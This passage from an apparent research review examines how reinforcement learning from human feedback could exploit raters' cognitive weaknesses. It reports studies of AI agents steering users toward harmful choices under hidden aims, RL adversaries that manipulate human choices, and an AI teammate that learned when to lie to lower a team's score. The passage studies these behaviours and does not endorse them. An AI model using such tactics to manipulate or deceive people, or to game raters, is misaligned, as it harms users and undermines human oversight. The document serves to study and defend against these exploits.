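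Gigerenzer argues that heuristics work in environments that suit them. The policy is part of the rater's environment, and training changes the policy, so a heuristic that usually works can fail. A forecaster should therefore list the cues that raters rely on and ask which of them a policy can produce without the quality that normally comes with them. The list should include sensible cues, because a catalogue restricted to proven errors would omit some of the cues most likely to be exploited.

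### The dispute over the size of nudge effects

Behavioural scientists have already used the catalogue to predict and change behaviour on a large scale. A nudge, such as a reminder or a preselected option, changes how a choice is presented without removing options or changing financial incentives much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants and found an average effect of d = 0.45, which later papers quote as 0.43. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At 0.43, a randomly chosen person who received the nudge would outscore a randomly chosen person who did not about 62% of the time.

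However, journals and researchers tend to publish successes, which inflates such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. The average effect fell to d = 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14. Overall, the data fitted an average of zero and a non-zero average about equally well. For nudges that change how people receive information about their options, an average of zero fitted about 34 times better than a non-zero one. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, a category that includes preselected options, the evidence was inconclusive.

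Reinforcement learning greatly amplifies the difference between these two averages. If a feature appears in 5% of the reference policy's outputs, a developer using the published average, d = 0.43, would expect raters to prefer outputs with the feature 62% of the time, and training at β = 0.1 to raise its share to about 87%. Using the corrected average, d = 0.04, the developer would expect a 51% preference and a share of only about 8% after the same training.

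Neither figure can safely be applied to raters, because the effects vary so much. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They also point out that, if publication bias is severe, 95% of effects lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08. If the effects follow a bell curve with that spread, only about 56% of them go in the intended direction. The catalogue would then be unreliable even for predicting the direction of an effect, which is all its entries are supposed to do.

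Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the assumption that nudge effects follow a bell curve. The models that correct for publication bias assume a symmetric spread. Because 91% of the observed estimates are positive, models that centre the spread near zero must infer a large number of unpublished negative results. A lopsided spread, with many small positive effects and a few large ones, would fit the same data without them. Using a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This is a fair objection to the claim that nudges do nothing, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who has to decide before the experiment whether a nudge belongs among the positive results.

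Data Colada, a blog on research methods, goes further and calls both the raw and the corrected averages meaningless because they combine results that have no common measure. Researchers who have tried to explain the variation have had little success. Hu and colleagues (2025) pooled fourteen earlier meta-analyses of nudges covering 1,638 studies. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, the average was d = 0.27, or about zero after a correction for small studies, and neither the domain nor the setting reliably explained the differences. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 269 meta-analyses of incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, and much of the variation remained unexplained.

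Preselected options are among the most dependable nudges, but their effects still vary. In their 2025 review, Szaszi and colleagues describe a study in which one such default had a significant effect in ten of eleven groups of participants, but the effect size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. In another study, patients who received a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than patients who had to book their own. Szaszi and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet reliably predict whether a nudge will work, do nothing or backfire in a new setting.

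This variation makes forecasting harder, because an optimizer can search for the variants with the strongest effects. By Replication Index's calculation, the model behind the figure of 0.04 implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between true effects. If someone drew fifty nudges from such a distribution and measured each one accurately, the best would have an expected effect of about 0.7. Some of the spread comes from differences between settings, so the gain in any one setting would be smaller. Still, reinforcement learning tries many variants on the same kind of task and reinforces the ones that score well. A bias with an average effect near zero can therefore produce a strong exploit in a form that the average would not predict.

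### How well experts forecast behavioural experiments

People who know the catalogue well might make better predictions than could be made from the catalogue alone, because they can judge how a bias will play out in a particular setting. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested this in *Predicting Experimental Results*, using 15 financial or psychological ways of motivating people to work at a tedious task. They asked 208 academic experts, along with students and members of the public, to forecast the results. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But experts were no better than non-experts at ranking the treatments, and an expert's citations, academic rank and field were unrelated to accuracy.

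The second result is more discouraging because forecasting exploits mostly means ranking candidates. The experts were better at judging how much people would do, which can come from knowing typical results for a familiar kind of task, but not at judging which psychological technique would work best.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) provides a harder test, because most of its trials had never been published. It covers every eligible trial run by two American government teams that specialise in nudges, 126 trials with more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in published academic studies. Part of the academic figure comes from one doubtful paper, in which telling shoppers that organic and regular bananas cost the same appeared to triple the organic share. Data Colada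 calculates that the academic average drops to 6.4 points without that paper.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results. The median prediction for the government trials was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. Among practitioners who ran nudges for a living, the median was 1.95 points. The researchers suspect that the other forecasters extrapolated from published successes. If so, the practitioners were more accurate because they had seen results in a similar setting, including failures. In RLHF, the equivalent of these practitioners would be a developer with records of earlier training runs.

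Megastudies directly compare how well treatments work. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines them as very large field experiments that test many treatments at once, in one sample and with one objective outcome. It recommends the method because surprisingly little is known about which approaches work better than others. One megastudy assigned 61,293 members of a gym chain to 53 programmes. According to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*, the best programme offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout and raised weekly visits by up to 27%. Milkman and her colleagues had asked outside judges to forecast the results, but the judges failed to predict which programmes would do best.

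Psychological insight does sometimes lead to a successful method. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that an algorithm based on the idea that people like regular patterns beat every rival in a contest to steer choices. But finding out that this was the right idea required running the contest.

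### Markets as an earlier optimizer of human choice

Firms try out prices, contracts and advertisements and keep the ones that sell. This is a slow form of optimization against human choice, and its history might show which weaknesses an optimizer finds. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that competition makes exploiting these weaknesses normal. If a weakness offers an unusual profit, some firm will exploit it, just as shoppers fill whichever supermarket queue is shortest. A firm that refuses loses business to one that doesn't, so exploitation doesn't depend on anyone's bad character. The argument resembles the case for expecting exploits from RLHF and, like that case, is a level 1 forecast that doesn't name the weaknesses.

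The best-documented cases involve self-control. DellaVigna reports on three American health clubs where members could pay $10 a visit or about $80 a month. Those who chose the monthly contract came 4.8 times a month on average, so they paid about $17 a visit.

Economists explain why people buy gym memberships they seldom use with a model in which people multiply every future benefit and cost by an extra factor β, unrelated to the β of RLHF, when weighing it against something immediate. Suppose a workout takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 10 units of health later, and a woman's β is 0.5. A week ahead, she wants to go, because both the effort and the benefit lie in the future and the factor cancels. On the day, she counts the benefit as 5 against an effort of 6 and stays at home. If she wrongly believes her β is 0.8, she expects to count the benefit as 8 and go, so she buys a membership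 she will seldom use. Members might instead buy the contract to push themselves to exercise, but survey answers and renewal records fit the explanation that they overestimate β better.

Credit cards show the same pattern. In a field experiment reported by Lawrence Ausubel in 1999, a card company offered some customers an introductory interest rate two percentage points lower, and others a two-point cut in the rate that applied afterwards. Based on what customers later borrowed, the introductory cut saved them about $20 over six months, and the later cut about $25 over the following fifteen. Yet the introductory cut attracted 2.5 times as many additional customers. Ausubel interpreted this to mean that people didn't expect to keep borrowing once the low rate ended.

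Hidden fees work in a similar way. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 why competition does not always remove them. A hotel can advertise a cheap room and make its money on the minibar. A rival that warned customers about minibars would gain little, because they could still book the first hotel's cheap room and bring their own drinks.

In each case the attraction comes before the decision and the cost comes after it. Raters are in a similar position, since they usually judge an output before anyone has used it. The market evidence therefore suggests a level 2 forecast that isn't in the list of biases: exploits will concentrate in problems that appear only after the rating, such as code that fails later or advice that is pleasant to hear and bad to follow. Raters may be even easier to exploit this way than customers, because a gym member eventually sees the bill, while a rater may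 judge hundreds of answers and never learn which failed. DellaVigna notes that experience can reduce people's mistakes in markets, but helps less with decisions they make rarely and with little feedback.

Firms mostly found these exploits before economists described them. Economists had discussed people breaking their plans since the 1950s, but Laibson published the modern form of the self-control model in 1997, and in 2004 DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier worked out which contracts a firm should offer customers with self-control problems. Health clubs were selling monthly memberships long before that. They didn't need the model, because they could see which contracts made money. The later theory explains why several different practices work, which helps in guessing where the next one will appear, but that is a weaker achievement than predicting the first.

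In one experiment, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues started from laboratory findings in psychology and applied them to a South African lender's loan offers. Some letters compared the interest rate with a competitor's, framed as either a gain or a loss. Others suggested uses for the money or included a photograph. None of these features changed the terms of the loan, and the customers were experienced, with a median of three earlier loans from the same lender. NBER's *A Field Experiment in the Consumer Credit Market* reports that several features raised demand and several had no effect. Each effective feature raised demand as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by one to four percentage points.

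The catalogue thus included some powerful exploits but gave no way to distinguish them from the ineffective ones. The researchers concluded that firms may need to experiment to find which features work. A reinforcement learning algorithm runs such experiments automatically, at far lower cost than a bank mailing letters.

### Does a manipulative agent need the catalogue?

If the catalogue contained the most effective ways to influence people, an AI agent that had it should influence them more than an agent without it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomized experiment with 233 people that comes close to testing this. Each participant considered three hypothetical problems, either purchases or emotional difficulties such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had four options, one good and three harmful. Participants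 rated the options before and after talking with an AI agent for at least ten turns.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. A neutral agent was instructed to help the user. A second agent had a hidden aim of steering the user toward a particular harmful option and earned points for success. A third had the same aim, plus a list of established manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

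| Share of cases in which participants switched to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional difficulties | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures, including 35.8% for the neutral agent, but in both sets the hidden aim had a large effect and the list of tactics had almost none.

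The experiment compared an agent that received a list of tactics with one that had to think of its own, so it doesn't show that psychological knowledge is useless for manipulation. The agent without the list was still GPT-4o, which had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including popular accounts of most of these tactics. It also had the user's personality scores and instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points between the two agents. In the participants' ratings of the options, the list seemed to strengthen the influence for purchases and weaken it for emotional problems.

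The result means that developers can't prevent these exploits in RLHF by keeping the catalogue away from the model, because a pretrained policy already produces many of the listed behaviours some of the time, and reward can make them more common without anyone naming them. But the experiment involved no training, so it can't show which tactics reward would have selected.

The agent with the list relied most on making the user feel good, which accounted for 46% of its responses to emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases. It used diversion and urgency more often for purchases than for emotional problems (23% against 14% for diversion, and 3% against 0.3% for urgency). It rarely fabricated information for either topic. Someone with only the list would not have known these proportions, or that they would change with the topic.

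The list may even have made participants more suspicious of the agent. Among those who discussed purchases, 29% of participants whose agent had both the aim and the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, compared with 13% of those whose agent had only the aim. The group whose agent had the tactics was also somewhat less likely to find the agent helpful, at 79% against 87%. These are differences of only six and three people in groups of 38, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, they matter for training on approval, because a rater who notices a tactic will probably mark the answer down. Training could then first remove the tactics that people recognise most easily, which include many that psychologists have named.

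## Laboratory adversaries trained against models of human choice

The GPT-4o agents that steered people toward harmful options had instructions to do so. Reinforcement learning can also learn to steer people from only a reward for success. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this in three small laboratory games and then studied the strategies it learned.

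These games are much simpler than judging a written answer, so researchers can list every move open to the optimizer, build a choice model from the behaviour of hundreds of people, and predict how far the optimizer will push other people. They can then measure the error of that prediction, which is a level 4 forecast in the terms used earlier.

### Training an adversary on a copy of the player

Researchers first have people play a game that nobody is manipulating, and record each choice and its outcome. They then fit a recurrent neural network to these records. The network keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarizes what has happened to the player so far. It updates this state after every trial and uses it to assign a probability to each possible next choice. Fitting adjusts the network until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

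The simple learning rule described earlier fixes in advance how experience turns into preference, whereas a recurrent network can learn this from the data. If many people switch sides after two disappointments, the network can learn this pattern even if no researcher anticipated it. Dezfouli and colleagues used tiny networks of three to ten units, depending on the game.

The researchers then freeze the network and train an adversary against it. The adversary is a reinforcement learning agent that controls what the simulated player experiences, such as which choices are rewarded. It usually receives the frozen network's internal state as input, and it earns its own reward whenever the player produces the target behavior. Early choices affect later ones, so the adversary has to plan over the whole game.

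Training the adversary directly on people would have been far too slow. For the first game, the researchers tried 18 configurations of the adversary, tested each at nine points during training, and ran 2,000 simulated games per test. The tests alone required more than 32 million simulated choices, compared with about 48,000 choices made by the people whose behaviour the network imitated.

In the last step, new people play against the finished adversary. The network now follows each person's choices instead of making its own. It updates its internal state to match, and the adversary uses that state to decide what happens next.

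RLHF has much the same setup, with the reward model in place of the frozen network. But a reward model predicts how a person will judge a single output, while the networks in these experiments predict a person's next choice from everything they have experienced in the task so far.

### Two options and fifty rewards

In the first game, the player chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, a smiling or sad face shows whether she has won a cent, but she never learns what the other square would have paid. The adversary tries to make her prefer one square, the target. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials, because otherwise it could pay for the target every time and never for the other.

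Dezfouli and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 simulated players who followed Q-learning, which in this game amounts to the basic learning rule with noisy choice. The adversary had no information about which rule the players followed, but it got them to choose the target on 73.4% of trials, almost the same as the 73.8% it achieved against the network fitted to them.

For the human version, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 484 people from an earlier experiment. The adversary reached 76.4% against this network and 70% against 157 new people. People's shift from the 50% that equal rewards might suggest was about three quarters of what the choice model predicted. The researchers suggest that the shift may have been smaller because the two groups of participants differed.

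The researchers worked out the adversary's tactics by watching it play against the fitted network. It first places a run of rewards on the target. Once the player has settled there, it uses up the other side's rewards when she is unlikely to choose that side. For example, suppose that under the learning rule, some early wins have raised the target's value to 0.84 while the other side's value is 0.5. With s = 5, the player chooses the other side about 15% of the time. If her preference stayed at that level, she would find only about four of the 25 rewards there.

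After the opening run, the adversary rewards only some of the target choices. This saves rewards for later and barely weakens the player's preference. If she strays, it briefly rewards the target more often to bring her back. One simulated player tended to alternate. She would try the other side, win nothing, and return to the target on the next trial. The adversary learned to place a reward on the other side just after she had left it.

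The adversary used a different strategy against the Q-learners. During the first half, it gave a few rewards on the target and none on the other side, which kept the chance of a target choice at around 70% to 80%. Near the end, it gave out the other side's rewards and rewarded the target more often to cancel their effect.

The researchers then tested each adversary against the other's type of opponent, using simulated players in both cases. The adversary built for people got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the adversary built for Q-learners got the network fitted to people to choose it 58.1% of the time. Each had between a fifth and a third of the advantage of an adversary trained on the right kind of player. Using the textbook learning rule to forecast how reinforcement learning would exploit people would therefore have predicted mostly the wrong tactics.

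It is less clear how much of the 70% reflects a cognitive weakness. The player sees only the results of her own choices, and the adversary places rewards where she won't see them. An ideal reasoner with the same observations might also conclude that the target pays better, especially if she assumed that the payoffs didn't react to her. By the test suggested earlier for the rater with three minutes, part of this exploit comes from missing information, and part comes from how seldom the player goes back to check the other side.

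### Rare signals

In the second game, nothing is hidden from the player. She sees 350 shapes, one at a time, and must press the space bar for the "go" shape, which appears on 90% of trials, but not for the rare "no-go" shape. The adversary decides only when the no-go shapes appear, not how many there are, and in this game it doesn't see how the player responds.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 770 people who saw the no-go shapes at random times, then tested the adversary on 139 others. Average errors rose 23%, from 9.5 to 11.7. Both groups included only people who made fewer than 32 errors, so the result applies to fairly attentive players.

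The adversary spread the no-go shapes over the whole session but put more of them toward the end. People in the original data made more mistakes on these shapes as the session went on. Putting all the no-go shapes at the end would probably have backfired, because players would have needed to stay alert only briefly.

All the information was on the screen, so these extra errors came from the players' attention or self-control. The effect was smaller than in the first game, which would make sense if hidden information accounts for much of the 70%. But the adversary also had less control here, since it set only the timing and couldn't adapt to the player.

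### Building trust and spending it

In the third game, a human investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and sends any part of it to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the adversary can return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount.

The network learned from 232 people who played as investors against a trustee that repaid at random. The investors generally sent more after a generous repayment. To earn as much as possible, a trustee therefore has to repay generously early on and decide when to stop.

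The researchers trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings. It repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply. If an investor began by sending only about 20% of her money, it returned up to 75% to encourage her. It returned nothing in the final round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

The researchers trained a second adversary to make the two players' total earnings equal, and tested it on 155 people. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third leaves each player with 20. If she sends 4, she keeps 16 and the trustee has at most 12, so no repayment can make that round equal. This adversary therefore also repaid generously in early rounds to raise the investments, and later repaid roughly in proportion to them. It left a smaller gap in earnings than either the greedy adversary or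 the random trustee.

Both adversaries would thus have repaid a cautious investor generously at first. Her early experience, which a learning rule uses to predict the next repayment, would have been a poor guide to which adversary she was facing.

### Named biases and unfamiliar situations

Dezfouli and colleagues call the habits their adversaries exploited distilled, implicit generalisations of traditional cognitive biases, but leave the connection to particular biases for future research. Some of the tactics have obvious counterparts. For example, the opening run of rewards resembles the order effect in the bias catalogue. The trick with the alternating player relies on a habit that other players may not share and that isn't among the eleven biases listed earlier. The researchers didn't remove the tactics one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

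The adversary could learn to exploit these habits without labels for them, using only a network that predicted what people would do. The researchers could then read the tactics from simulated games before anyone new had played. For a small game, this method can produce level 3 forecasts without the catalogue.

Such a forecast depends on the network predicting accurately in situations that the adversary creates. The original data came from people playing ordinary games. An optimizer looks for whatever makes the network predict a high score, which can lead it to situations those players never reached, where the network's predictions may be poor. Dezfouli and colleagues warn about this problem, called extrapolation error in machine learning, and kept their networks small partly to avoid it. The gold-score experiments of Gao and colleagues showed the same danger with reward models.

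Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that researchers who use the method to design experiments can respond to a failed prediction by adding the new data, refitting the network and retraining the adversary. They expect that repeating this will often lead to the desired behaviour, but they didn't test it. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they collected fresh comparisons during RLHF.

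A fitted network might also predict which people an adversary will be able to steer. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied the two-option and go/no-go games using networks with only four units. These were small enough to map their attractors, the preferences at which a player would settle if the same event kept happening. In the two-option game, the adversary moved the attractor for unrewarded choices from −0.24 to 1.11. If these values are log-odds, the chance of choosing an option rose from 44% to 75%. They conclude that the adversary changes how the player responds to events in general, not just individual choices.

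George and colleagues report that a person's attractor before any manipulation predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The roughly 36% of people who resisted had started out close to indifferent between the options. As an audit, George and colleagues propose fitting a small network to each user's behaviour and looking for attractors that drift outside the normal range.

The correlation may be less impressive than it looks. If susceptibility means the distance a person moved from her own baseline, the baseline is part of both quantities. Even if people's end points were unrelated to their baselines, and equally spread out, the slope would be −1 and the correlation about −0.71. The reported slope is −0.86. A better test would be whether the baseline predicts a person's final behaviour, or how much she loses.

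### A contest between models and intuition

The two-option game comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, a year before the adversarial experiments. They wanted to know whether quantitative models could steer people better than psychological principles could. They called the first approach choice engineering and the second choice architecture, Richard Thaler's term for using behavioural economics to influence choices.

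Entrants had to place 25 rewards on each side, as the adversary did. On the static track, they submitted a fixed schedule for all 100 trials. On the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could react to each player's choices. The organisers judged the two tracks separately.

There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules. An engineer can use a choice model to search them by computer, while an architect must rely on rules of thumb, such as placing the target's rewards first and the other side's rewards last. Dan and Loewenstein compared these approaches on a simulated Q-learning player. CATIE, the other choice model in the comparison, combines averages of past outcomes with trends, inertia and exploration.

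| How the designer chose the schedule | Target choices, fixed schedule | Target choices, adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: the target's rewards first | 55% | not tested |
| Q-learning model (correct for this player) | 64% | 70% |
| CATIE model (wrong for this player) | 53% | 52% |

The correct model beat the rule of thumb by nine points, but the wrong model did slightly worse than the rule. Adapting to the player added six points when the model was correct and nothing when it was wrong.

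The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE and significantly outperformed those that used Q-learning or intuition. Yet in the same contest, the pattern-based algorithm of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues beat every other entry on either track.

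Both claims can be true because they concern different tracks of the competition. The CATIE schedule was fixed, while the regularity algorithm adapted to each player. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues submitted two versions of the regularity algorithm, and the differences they report between these versions and the best fixed schedule imply a figure between 64% and 65% for that schedule. The table compares these results with those of the adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues, which wasn't part of the competition but played the same game with people from the same online marketplace.

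| Method tested on people | Source of the tactics | Type of schedule | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity algorithm, first version | Psychological idea | Adaptive | 70.4% |
| Regularity algorithm, second version | Psychological idea | Adaptive | 69.2% |
| Adversary trained on a fitted network | Choice model | Adaptive | 70% |
| Best fixed schedule | Choice model | Fixed | 64–65% |
| Best fixed schedule by the regularity team | Psychological ideas | Fixed | about 64% |

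The methods differ mainly in whether they adapt. Among adaptive schedules, the psychological idea and the fitted network did about equally well, and the two fixed schedules also performed about the same as each other. The gap of five or six points between adaptive and fixed schedules is close to what adapting added in the simulation. So the 69.8% average of the two regularity versions, which favors intuition, and the CATIE schedule's win, which favors models, are both weak evidence about which approach is better.

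Even on the static track, the model's advantage is uncertain. In *Behind RaCaS*, a member of the regularity team writes that the team's best fixed schedule didn't differ significantly from the winner. The university's statement could still be true if it compares the winner with the intuitive schedules as a group. The team's schedule relied on three simple ideas: reward the target early, leave most of the other side's rewards until late, and hide the rest just after a win, when people seldom switch. The adversary trained by reinforcement learning found tactics much like the first and third on its own.

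### How the regularity algorithm worked

Colleagues who tested the team's fixed schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic. The team guessed that people might enjoy following a pattern, and designed the winning algorithm to give them one.

At first, the algorithm rewards every second choice of the target. It then lengthens the interval in stages to every fifth choice and later shortens it to every third. If the player tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only once she has committed to the target again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the algorithm makes rewards easier to get.

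The other side's rewards mostly appear on the same trials as the target's. A player who has spotted the pattern expects the target to win on those trials, so she is very unlikely to choose the other side. The algorithm places any remaining rewards in the final trials, when a strongly committed player has stopped exploring.

On average, players found about three quarters of their rewards on the target side. As they explored less, they found even fewer rewards on the other side, which seemed to confirm that the target was better. They won no more than they would have by choosing at random. Players who made 40% to 60% of their choices on the target side won 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

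Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take the result as evidence that people value regularity in itself, a preference that standard models of reward learning leave out. The experiment can't isolate that cause, because the algorithm also hid rewards on the other side. The adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues did the same, and it reached the same level without anyone building regularity into it. A schedule that hid rewards in the same way but delivered rewards irregularly would show how much the pattern adds. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that a feeling of control or a dislike of risk could also explain the algorithm's success.

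A tactic can therefore work well even if its designer is wrong about why it works. A forecaster who trusted the designer's explanation might expect orderly, predictable outputs to be a powerful exploit elsewhere, although the hidden rewards may have caused most of the effect.

### An AI teammate that chose when to lie

In the competition, the best model-based entry and the best intuition-based entry had similar results. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared adversaries that used either a fitted network or an existing psychological model to predict people, in a task closer to judging an AI model's answers. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with help from an AI assistant. For each question, the students gave their own answers, saw the assistant's, and discussed them. Each student then divided influence points among the four team members, including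 the assistant. The team scored the points given to members who had answered correctly, and was then told the right answer.

The assistant was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds. In the remaining 15, it chose when to lie in order to lower the team's score. It lied by supporting the answer of the team's most accurate player when that answer was wrong. To plan its lies, the assistant needed a model of how the students would distribute their trust.

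Twelve teams faced an assistant that used a trust model from psychology. This model counts a teammate's right and wrong answers, gives each kind a weight, and calculates an average level of trust:

trust = (1 + a · right answers) / (2 + a · right answers + b · wrong answers)

If both weights are 1, a teammate with eight right answers and two wrong ones earns a trust of 0.75. Early mistakes count the same as recent ones, and mistakes on easy questions count the same as mistakes on hard ones.

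The other 13 teams faced an assistant that used a small neural network, which Musaffar and colleagues had fitted to students' behaviour in the game. Its inputs included each member's accuracy over the previous five rounds. On teams left out of the fitting, the network predicted the division of influence better than the trust model, which was less accurate than assuming that everyone always receives an equal share.

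Average scores fell under both assistants, significantly for the network (p < 0.01) but not for the trust model (p = 0.12). The difference between the two was significant (p < 0.05). With only 12 teams, the non-significant result doesn't show that the trust model was harmless.

The assistants also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap. The one with the network planned five rounds ahead to minimise the team's score. The one with the trust model planned to the end of the game to maximise the difference its presence made, and its reward had an extra term to compensate for the model's poor performance. The study also had no assistant that lied at random, so it can't show how much of the damage came from clever timing and how much from having a teammate that was wrong more often.

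The students did become suspicious of the assistant with the network, and gave its answers steadily fewer points over the 15 rounds. But Musaffar and colleagues found that this happened only after the assistant had done significant harm, and that the teams didn't learn to rely more on their best player. Students also gave the assistant more points on hard questions, where they were least able to check its answers.

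They learned this much with immediate feedback after every question. Musaffar and colleagues caution that their network can't make its predictions without the same clear feedback, and that outside a trivia game people often find out late, or never, whether an answer was right.

### From two options to written answers

A rater also has two options, accepting an answer unchecked or taking the time to verify it, and her choice may depend on what happened the last few times. The earlier worked example of this used invented numbers, but researchers could measure the real ones with the methods of these laboratory games. They could give raters a long series of answers with known errors, vary the order, and record how the false positive rate changes. They could then fit a network to the records and use it to search for the order that would let the most errors through.

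Results from the go/no-go game suggest that raters will miss more errors when errors are rare and the session is long. Results from the trust and trivia games suggest that a good record will lead raters to accept later bad answers, at least until they discover some of them. A developer could measure these effects to decide how long rating sessions should last, or how often to insert answers with known errors to keep raters alert.

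A policy in ordinary RLHF has little opportunity to exploit these habits deliberately. The reward model scores each output separately, so the policy gets no extra reward when a good answer makes the rater less careful with the next one. The policy usually doesn't know who the rater is or what they have just seen. Raters also usually lack the feedback that players in these games learn from. These tactics become more relevant if training rewards an assistant for success over a long relationship with the same user, since it could then gain by building trust first.

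Written answers also give a policy far more freedom than the adversaries had. On each trial, the adversary in the two-option game could reward the left square, the right square, both or neither. The trivia assistant could only tell the truth or lie. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more ten-token sequences than the 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules.

About 48,000 choices were enough to fit a useful network for the two-option game because there was so little to learn. To build a similar model of people reading answers, researchers would have to describe each answer by a few features, such as its length, confidence and number of quotations. The adversary could then discover which of these features influence raters, and perhaps in which order to use them, but not exploits that depend on features the researchers left out. Finding those exploits requires real readers, or a simulation of them that responds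 to the whole text.

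## Simulated people as test subjects

The choice models in the laboratory games took a few numbers as input, such as which square a player chose and whether that choice earned a reward. Classical models of choice also take numbers as input. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble that pays $25 nine times in ten and $92 otherwise. A classical model receives only the amounts and probabilities, so rewording the offer doesn't change its prediction. A rater's errors can depend on wording, so forecasting exploits in written answers requires a model of people that takes text as input.

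Researchers turn large language models into simulated people by training them on records of human choices or by prompting them to answer as members of the public would. A developer could show such a simulation thousands of wrong answers and see which ones it accepts, before paying any raters.

### Centaur and Psych-101

The best-known simulation is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They gathered data from 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text to form a collection called Psych-101. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow best in which garden. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) reproduces part of a transcript in which the participant gets a very leafy tree in the North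 garden, presses J to reject it, and learns that planting it would have earned 50 points.

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They froze its weights and added small trainable components amounting to 0.15% of its size. They trained these components to predict the participants' choices, but not the rest of the text.

The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of the training data, and on experiments that Psych-101 doesn't contain. The table shows their scores converted into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made.

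| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments where the researchers compared them. The specialised model did especially badly when the task had a third option, where guessing would score 33%, because the researchers had fitted it to a task with only two options.

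Centaur is no longer the best model of its kind on every task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests smaller, similarly trained models on newer experiments. In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters assigned a typical probability of 79% to the choices people made, compared with 63% for Centaur.

Most of Psych-101 consists of learning and decision tasks, which have little in common with judging a written answer. Binz and colleagues plan to add social psychology and the psychology of language, along with details such as participants' ages and personalities. They acknowledge that most participants are from rich Western countries.

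### Does Centaur use the task or the person's habits?

Centaur predicts each choice from a transcript that includes the same person's earlier choices. People tend to repeat or alternate, so their earlier choices help predict the next one even if the task is unknown. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur beat the specialised models even when the transcript described no task, but did poorly on other tasks without the choice history.

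Liu and Ding ran similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions but kept the trial-by-trial record, and when they replaced the instructions with one to always answer J. When they deleted everything except the sequence of key presses, it still beat them on two tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

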